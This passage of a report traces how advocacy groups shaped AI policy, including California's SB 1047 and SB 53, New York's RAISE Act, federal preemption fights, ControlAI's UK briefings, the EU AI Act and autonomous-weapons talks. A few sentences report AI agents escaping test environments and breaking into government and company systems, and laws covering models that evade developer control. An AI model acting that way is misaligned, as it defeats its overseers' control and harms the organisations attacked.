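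SB 1047 had much stronger enforcement than those promises. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model killed or injured people, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

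### The amendments and the veto

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic sent the Assembly's Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter listing the changes it wanted, and promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them (Anthropic, 2024). Wiener amended the bill three weeks later and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs (Anthropic, 2024).

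These letters are unusually good evidence because they are dated and refer to particular clauses, but a change can have more than one cause. Anthropic wanted the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, and the amendments removed it. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the removal to several stakeholders' worries about bureaucracy. Calvin also told 80,000 Hours that California had a huge budget deficit, which gave the Appropriations Committee its own reason to avoid paying for a new regulator.

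House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design. Newsom vetoed it that September.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* instead emphasises industry pressure, noting that 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition.

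SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, casts doubt on the reasons he gave for his veto. It also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, regardless of where they are used, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues, so it resolves neither of his objections. It does leave out much of what companies had complained about, including the liability rules and the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. The burden on companies probably mattered more to Newsom than his message implied. But he had also asked for a law based on evidence, and by 2025 he had a report from experts he had appointed.

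The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of that expert group's three leaders. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the group nevertheless recommended policies much like those Newsom had just vetoed, apart from legal liability. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law. The campaigners deserve some indirect credit for the group's report, since Newsom commissioned it in response to a bill they had helped to write.

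### What survived in SB 53

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, another advocacy nonprofit, sponsored SB 53. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control, a danger that worries people concerned about existential risk. SB 53 does nothing, however, to stop companies from building more powerful systems.

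Wiener did not take up all of Anthropic's 2024 requests at once. The table follows six of them through both bills.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new regulator | Division abolished, but a board and some powers remained | Met |
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | Partly met | Met, though plans must cover certain topics |
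| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not met | Met, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Partly met | Met |
| No duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Not met | Met |
| After a catastrophe, the quality of the plan affects the company's liability | Met | Dropped |

The 15-day deadline is the closest thing to direct evidence that Anthropic influenced SB 53. New York's legislature chose 72 hours for a similar bill the same year, so 15 days was not an obvious choice. Anthropic had asked for 15 days in writing a year before SB 53 passed, and Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the company gave technical assistance with the new bill. Other companies may have asked for the same deadline in private.

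The last row is more surprising because SB 53, which advocates sponsored, requires less of AI companies on liability than Anthropic had offered to accept. In 2024 Anthropic called this kind of liability the core of its proposal, on the grounds that a company that has to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to prevent one. SB 53, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

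Anthropic supported SB 53 anyway, alongside the Future of Life Institute, the Existential Risk Observatory, trade unions and the children's group Common Sense Media. The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, but it overstates the coalition's size because Encode appears three times under slightly different names.

Committee staff also relied on campaigners' material to explain why AI is a concern. Their analysis quotes the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and a textbook by the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks. It uses the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* to explain how a machine can follow orders with disastrous results. That open letter therefore reached legislators two years after its publication, but there is no evidence that it changed a vote. *The AI Doc* can't have influenced either bill, because it premiered four months after Newsom signed SB 53.

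### Who asked for the late cuts

SB 53 was stronger in July 2025 than when it passed in September. Legislators amended it on 29 August, after the Appropriations Committee considered it in private, and again on 5 September.

| Subject | July 2025 | As passed | Who had raised it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | Unclear |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Unclear |
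| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Trade associations, which called even $1 million excessive |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Report if it could create a safety risk | Report only if someone dies or is hurt | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No | Anthropic, about SB 1047 |
| Casualties that make an event catastrophic | 100 | More than 50 | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan |

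The Assembly committee explained most of these changes by saying only that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Mebust said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener had also spoken to TechNet, a trade association. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted each edit, Wiener's office said it was unable to answer.

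The Secure AI Project is unlikely to have asked for the cut that weakened the reporting rule, because its own Thomas Woodside warned that someone who stole a model's weights could train away its safeguards. The one change in the table that made the law stricter is the easiest to trace, because Bauer-Kahan had told Wiener at a hearing that 100 deaths "seems like a lot".

OpenAI's influence is harder to judge. On 11 August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets a state office accept a federal rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict, but it makes no such allowance for the European code. This provision is much narrower than what OpenAI wanted, and it isn't clear whether Lehane's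 letter prompted it. The trade associations did not get the 60 days they had requested for companies to correct a violation before facing a fine.

Researchers could answer more of these questions with private messages, such as those OpenAI tried to subpoena from Encode. Encode's messages about SB 53 might be as useful to a historian as to a rival lobbyist, but campaigners have good reasons to keep their negotiations private while legislators are still considering a bill.

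### New York's version

Like SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires companies to publish a safety plan and report incidents. The tougher version that went to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it required companies to report the theft of a model even if nobody had been harmed. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

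The maximum fine fell by 90% in both states. New York may have copied the law that California had already passed, so the matching cuts don't prove that the same companies demanded both. Either way, advocates and sympathetic legislators chose the subject of both laws but had to give up most of the penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* similarly describes California's second attempt as a narrower bill that satisfied some critics but not all.

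### The vote against a moratorium

In May 2025, while SB 53 was still in the California legislature, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas suggested stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans put a moratorium into President Trump's budget bill. They later tied it to $42 billion in broadband grants, so states that kept enforcing their AI laws risked losing funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

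That margin exaggerates how firmly senators opposed the idea. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he knew it would fail. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and needed only a simple majority, so the outcome depended on whether a handful of them would defect. The most important of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

A few days before the vote, Blackburn and Cruz had agreed on a compromise. It would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The changes included protection for child-safety laws and for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Blackburn then abandoned the deal. She said it could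 let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*.

The terms of the deal and Blackburn's reasons for leaving it help to separate the groups that opposed the moratorium.

| Opponents | What they did | Trace in the deal or in Blackburn's statement |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | Legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected | States' right to protect their citizens |
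| Child-safety campaigners | Parents of children who had died appealed to legislators | Exemption for child-safety laws; "kids" |
| Music and creative industries | Campaigned against the moratorium | Exemption for the ELVIS Act; "creators" |
| AI safety advocates | Argued that it was a gift to the industry | None |

State officials had the best access. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes a virtual meeting that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, held on 18 June with Blackburn and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee. Blackburn therefore heard from her own state's attorney general less than two weeks before she decided. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors' letter, which made it easier for Republican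 senators to defy the White House.

The music industry had an obvious connection too, since Nashville is in Tennessee. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* presents the vote as a victory for creative groups. The exemption for the ELVIS Act supports this claim, though trade publications tend to credit their own readers with influencing events.

Groups that campaign on existential risk are much harder to find. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* mentions "AI safety advocates" alongside state and local lawmakers, but the phrase could equally describe people who work on present harms. Some of these groups may have been among the hundreds of organisations and officials who signed the letters Cantwell released, or may have briefed senators without leaving a public record. They lack the evidence that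 child-safety groups and musicians can point to, such as an exemption written for them or a mention by the senator who broke the deal.

Cruz and Blackburn had opposite motives in explaining the deal's collapse, yet both pointed to outside pressure. Blackburn said the wording was unacceptable to "those who need these protections the most", and Cruz complained that "outside interests opposed that deal". The evidence that outsiders changed the result is therefore strong. There is little evidence that existential risk motivated them, although the groups behind SB 53 benefited greatly, because a ten-year moratorium could have made their bill unenforceable before Newsom could sign it.

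### Preemption after the vote

The White House kept pursuing preemption. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, Trump directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. Such an order doesn't repeal any state law. By March 2026, Republicans had twice failed to attach preemption to unrelated bills and hoped to add it to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

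Later that month the White House published a framework for Congress that appears to match Blackburn's concerns almost point by point. She had spoken of kids, creators and conservatives, and AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that the framework's principles included protecting children, respecting intellectual property and preventing censorship. Neil Chilson, a Republican former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thought it covered "basically all the key sticking points", and Blackburn called it a roadmap. Catastrophic risk was not among the principles that AP listed.

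In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a federal bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defined catastrophic risk in almost the same way as SB 53, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It would also require "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework". Both terms and the revenue figure are in SB 53. So much shared wording is hard to explain unless the federal drafters worked from California's law or from something based on it.

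Encode and its partners can claim part of the credit for this. They sponsored SB 53, which the federal drafters seem to have copied, but late amendments in 2025 added the $500 million threshold and the term "frontier AI framework", and nobody has identified who wrote those amendments. The federal draft was also tougher than SB 53 in some ways, requiring independent audits every six months and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

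In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave state protections for minors in place. Child-safety groups could therefore keep campaigning in state capitals, while the groups behind SB 53 could no longer win new state laws on their main subjects. The child-safety groups had probably shown in 2025 that they could stop a bill that ignored them. There is also a practical case for the distinction. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks because they cross state lines.

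The November elections changed the outlook. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act's ban into "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

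The timing of Trahan's change suggests that the election best explains it. She released her proposal 16 days after the vote, and a Democrat who expects her party to control the House in January has less need to compromise with Republicans. Several groups might also claim credit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties nonprofit, had opposed each federal attempt since December 2025, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had objected to the administration's plans.

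At a panel on 1 December, the two sides still disagreed strongly. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Fiefia's objection to a three-year freeze: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill with the same main parts as SB 53: published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued that different rules in each state would burden small businesses most. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

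The threat of preemption can weaken a state law even if Congress never acts. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's objection that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed, but Colorado might have replaced the original anyway.

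### *The Social Dilemma* and the lawsuits against Meta

The most specific claim that a film led to legal action concerns social media. The Center for Humane Technology writes that 42 state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 for knowingly designing addictive features that harm children, and that they "directly cited" *The Social Dilemma* "as a catalyst for the suit". If true, this was an important success for a campaign on present harms, and a possible model for *The AI Doc*.

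The Center names no attorney general and quotes no statement, so its claim remains unconfirmed. Checking it would mean reading several complaints, because 33 states sued together in federal court in October 2023 and the other attorneys general filed separately. Even if a complaint mentions *The Social Dilemma*, that might not show that the film prompted the lawsuit. Facebook had published a response to the film, so a lawyer could cite the film simply as evidence that the company knew of the criticism.

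An attorney general's statement that the film prompted the investigation would be much stronger evidence, especially if it dated from before the suits, when nobody was yet competing for credit.

The timing suggests that Frances Haugen's disclosures did more than *The Social Dilemma* to prompt the attorneys general's investigation into Instagram. The film reached Netflix in September 2020, more than a year before a group of attorneys general announced the investigation in November 2021. Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had made public the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers only weeks before the announcement. Prosecutors can also do much more with a company's own documents than with a documentary. The film may still have prepared some of them, and the parents who wrote to them, to take Haugen seriously.

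The Center also says that the film "laid the cultural groundwork" for legal action and "helped spur" a separate group of lawsuits by families and school districts. These claims are so vague that hardly any document could contradict them. The claim about the attorneys general is better because a single quotation could prove it. Until someone produces that quotation, the case for the film's influence is much weaker than the case for Encode's part in SB 53, or even for the child-safety campaigners' part in defeating the moratorium.

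## Britain, the European Union and the United Nations: tracing what campaigners changed

Two members of Britain's House of Lords have thanked ControlAI, an AI campaign group. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He thanked ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech", according to the official parliamentary record (Hansard, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, of Labour, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence and also thanked the group (Hansard, 2026).

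Britain still has no law on the most powerful AI systems. The European Union has one, though it is less clear how much campaigners influenced it.

### ControlAI's numbers

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes running ControlAI's British campaign. She held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026, 140 of them first briefings. She gave 126 of these briefings to legislators and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% of the briefings were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

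*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza, reports that 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The post discloses that its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. Its figures come largely from ControlAI, though anyone can check the published signatures.

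About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so about 47 people must have signed without a briefing, for example by email. García Martínez says that once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing their colleagues. Emails from the public produced far fewer signatures. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000, which led to five to ten signatures according to the post, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

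ControlAI gives no cost for the British campaign. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) mentions only "a small budget" and fewer than 15 staff. About three people worked on the British briefings for 16 months, or about four person-years, which works out to roughly 31 signatures per person-year. This excludes the work of colleagues who dealt with the press and built the email tool. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, the group estimates that $50 million a year would give it "a concrete chance" of winning an international ban.

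ControlAI's signature totals don't show an acceleration, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The group had at least 110 signatures by January, after about 14 months, or about eight a month. It added about 15 in the next three months, and at the end of July Fortune (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125". The most sympathetic legislators may have already signed, or the staff may have moved on to asking for a ban.

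The post by lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. That ranking depends on whether one counts the peers and devolved legislators who bring ControlAI's total to 125. ControlAI signed up about 46 MPs in 16 months. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in about 12 months, more than twice as many per month. But the People's Pledge had a popular cause and Boris Johnson's early support, whereas most legislators had never heard anyone explain superintelligence.

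### What a signature is worth

ControlAI's statement is three sentences long, not counting a clause in praise of specialised AI. ControlAI first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then claims that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and finally asks Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

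A legislator can sign this without personally believing that AI might cause human extinction, because the statement attributes that view to others. Labour MPs who signed were also asking for something their party had already promised voters. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the promise from Labour's 2024 manifesto. The new government repeated it in the King's Speech that July (Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King’s Speech*), two months before the briefings began.

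The signatures do show that politicians will sign a statement about extinction. When ControlAI first tested the statement, several MPs and staffers said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". A signature from a member of the governing party can also have some influence, even when the request is mild. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* notes that many open letters come from government MPs trying to change the government's position.

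A better test of commitment is whether legislators go on to do something harder.

| Request | Date | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a statement asking for the promised regulation | By May 2026 | 93 at Westminster, about half of them MPs |
| Co-sponsor an amendment allowing ministers to shut down AI systems in an emergency | March 2026 | 11 MPs |
| Sign a letter supporting a ban on superintelligence | September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers |

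The letter is the best evidence that ControlAI had won more than polite agreement, because the ban it called for goes well beyond Labour's manifesto. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). But they signed after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, so the briefings may not have been their only reason for signing.

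Even then, ControlAI's 46 or so MPs were only about 7% of the House of Commons. In the Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law, another of lgonza's comparisons, 412 MPs, or 64%, signed a motion. Signing a motion is easy, but with that many signatures ministers could see that a bill would pass. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after that campaign began.

### Two debates and a bill

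Andrea claims that ControlAI's coalition "led to" the two Lords debates in January. The peers' thanks partly support this. Lord Fairfax also asked for official recognition of the extinction threat, a ban on developing superintelligence in Britain, and an international agreement, all of which ControlAI wants. But he told the House that he had been interested in the subject since his twenties and had spoken about it two years earlier, before the briefings began. His formal question was about a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service. ControlAI evidently helped him make his case, but he might well have raised the subject anyway.

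Campaigners did not persuade every peer in the second debate. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce one. He instead supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and asked the government to consult on the pros and cons of compelling companies to open their models for safety testing. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. On 3 February, Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, asked when superintelligence would arrive and what it would do to Britain. The minister began by saying that there was "considerable debate" about it (Hansard, 2026).

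The campaign's clearest product is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), and has published the text. It defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities.

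But the bill had little chance of becoming law. Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills seldom pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government refused its support the same day but remained open to narrower measures on national security. Parliament set the next debate on the bill for 13 November.

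### What the British government did

While ControlAI was collecting signatures, the government moved away from the promise in its statement. It had planned a short bill requiring companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute for testing. In June 2025, Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By September, the government had still not listed a bill on frontier AI, the most advanced general systems.

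Companies had much better access to the people making these decisions. Using official disclosures, lgonza counts 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair, since ministers have good reasons to talk to companies and ControlAI was mostly trying to meet backbenchers. Access to ministers still matters, though, because backbenchers can't introduce a government bill.

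On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an agreement that people must always keep control of AI. ControlAI's open letter, published in September, had asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The letter may have influenced his promise, but the timing and the similarity alone do not show that it did.

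Burnham's warning more likely had other causes. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a serious cyberattack, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The AI Security Institute had also written to him about the growing risks. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thought it took both to get him "truly exercised" about AI. The G20 was an obvious place to raise the subject anyway, because Britain was about to chair it. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham didn't take over until July. The four guardrails listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* include openness about risks and independent checks on developers, but not the ban that the campaign letter called for.

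Parliamentary committees had also been calling for legislation. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, with a regulator that could pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee's reason, according to the summary of its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was that AI agents had escaped from test environments and got into government systems. ControlAI may still have made some MPs readier to draw conclusions from those incidents.

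### General-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act

In Brussels, campaigners tried to change a law that was already being written. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so a program for screening job applicants counted as high-risk. It had no rules for general-purpose AI, such as a language model that can screen applicants, write poems and do many other things. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute asked the European Union to include such systems in the Act.

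The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament each then wrote their own version before negotiating a final text.

| Date | Document or event | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | No specific rules |
| August 2021 | Future of Life Institute's comments | Should be covered |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | Named, but developers largely exempt |
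| May 2022 | Council draft under France | Developers take on some of the duties for high-risk systems |
| September 2022 | OpenAI's paper for European officials | GPT-3 is not high-risk in itself |
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Duties for systems that could have high-risk uses, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for developers of "foundation models" |
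| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct instead of binding rules |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Duties for all developers, and more for the most powerful models |

The Institute made its request before any official draft mentioned general-purpose AI, so the timing is consistent with its claim to have had an influence. But the first official text to name these systems, Slovenia's draft, did roughly the opposite of what the Institute wanted. It would have placed the duties on a company that put a general-purpose model to a risky use, and usually not on the model's developer. Google and Microsoft favoured that division of responsibility.

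France's draft of May 2022 therefore needs more explanation than Slovenia's. The Institute was lobbying for the change, but the drafts do not show who persuaded the officials. The officials might have realised on their own that a small firm using someone else's model can't fix faults in that model.

The Council's text can't have been a response to ChatGPT, because ambassadors had approved it in mid-November 2022, before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT probably had much more effect on the Parliament, which had not yet settled its position. By mid-March 2023, the Parliament's two lead negotiators were circulating proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI.

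The Institute's pause letter appeared about a week later, so it didn't start that drafting either. But it did reach legislators while they were deciding what to write. In April, twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act published an open letter that mentioned it. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI within the Act.

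Campaigners focused on AI's present harms also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. That same month, the AI Now Institute and more than 50 researchers and organisations argued against exempting it. They were worried about problems such as biased training data, and they objected to letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The two camps often disagree, but both wanted duties for the companies that build the models, which makes it harder to credit either camp with the result.

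Companies had some success as well. OpenAI argued in its 2022 paper, which *Time* later obtained, that the Act should not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, and the Parliament's text did not classify them that way. In the autumn of 2023, the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha opposed binding rules for foundation models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers. France, which had added developers' duties to the Council's draft, now joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace them with codes of conduct.

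They failed, and under the final Act developers of general-purpose models must document the models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of those models must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the possible risks, wording close to that of people who worry about existential risk.

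The Future of Life Institute probably made some difference, though mostly before ChatGPT was released. After the release, the Parliament would almost certainly have written rules for general-purpose AI without any prompting. But the Council had already accepted such rules in principle, so in late 2023 the three governments had to argue for removing duties that both the Council and the Parliament had put into the text. That is harder than resisting a new idea, and whoever got general-purpose AI into the early drafts helped put the governments in that position.

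### *Slaughterbots* at the United Nations

Diplomats saw the Future of Life Institute's short drama about killer drones on 13 November 2017, at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held alongside talks in Geneva. The Campaign, a coalition of nonprofits, wants a treaty on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The danger in the film is that people use such weapons for mass killing, not that an AI escapes human control.

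Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, before *Slaughterbots* came out, and in December 2016 they had agreed to set up the expert group that was meeting for the first time that week. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

Some of the diplomats were unimpressed. Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the meeting, told reporters at the end of the week that "the robots are not taking over the world" and warned against dramatising the issue. Stuart Russell, who appears in the film, later recalled that a Russian ambassador had dismissed the film as science fiction about weapons 25 or 30 years away. Within weeks, by Russell's account, a Turkish manufacturer was advertising a small drone with some of the abilities shown in the film. Russell was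 arguing a case, but UN investigators reported in 2021 that drones of that type, the Kargu-2, had been used in Libya.

The best-known criticism came from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December, he accepted that much of the technology existed but disputed four assumptions behind the plot:

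- governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody would develop a good defence;
- governments would fail to keep the drones from terrorists;
- terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks with them.

Russell and three colleagues from the Institute replied in the same magazine that mass production was the point, since one person could launch as many cheap weapons as they could afford. The exchange brought out arguments that the film had no room for. It also suggests a weakness in using vivid fiction with experts, who may debate whether the plot is realistic and neglect the proposal.

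The Campaign counted 22 countries in favour of a ban at the end of that week, 26 the following April and 30 by the end of 2019. The film may have helped persuade some of them, but the number was already growing before its release. China was the only leading military power to join, and it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development. In 2019 the expert group produced eleven non-binding guiding principles. The Institute released a second *Slaughterbots* film in late 2021, just before a conference that could have opened treaty negotiations. Russia and others objected, and the conference did not open them.

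Supporters of a treaty then turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, although resolutions can't oblige any country to give up a weapon. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. In November 2025 an Assembly committee supported further work on the subject by 156 to 5, but the five now included the United States as well as Russia.

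In Geneva in September 2025, 42 countries said the expert group's draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. The group had two more sessions planned for 2026 before reporting to a review conference in November. Its task was only to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but nine years after the first film, campaigners were still asking for a mandate to start negotiations.

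### Access, timing and votes

More than 120 countries, a majority, now support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the campaigners in Geneva still lack the agreement of the countries most able to build them. A film that frightens the public might eventually change a democracy's position by leading voters to press their government. Showing it to diplomats is less promising, because they follow instructions from their governments. The same would apply to the treaty that ControlAI wants, which would achieve little without the United States and China.

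The Future of Life Institute had an advantage over the other two campaigns because, in 2021, the European Union had already decided to pass a law and had left something out of the draft. Officials had to deal with the omission one way or another, and a majority of governments and legislators could settle it. The other campaigns also had access to officials. ControlAI met well over a hundred legislators, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots could hold events inside UN buildings.

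Britain has had one comparable opening, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that ministers intend to pass. Sobel drafted his amendment on emergency shutdowns to this bill with ControlAI's help. By September ministers had rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In October, however, they were considering using the same bill to require reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that AI systems attack, and not on the companies that build the systems. An amendment settling that question would be a much smaller victory than a ban on superintelligence, but would be more likely to become law.

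## Whether the films are fair to the evidence and to their critics

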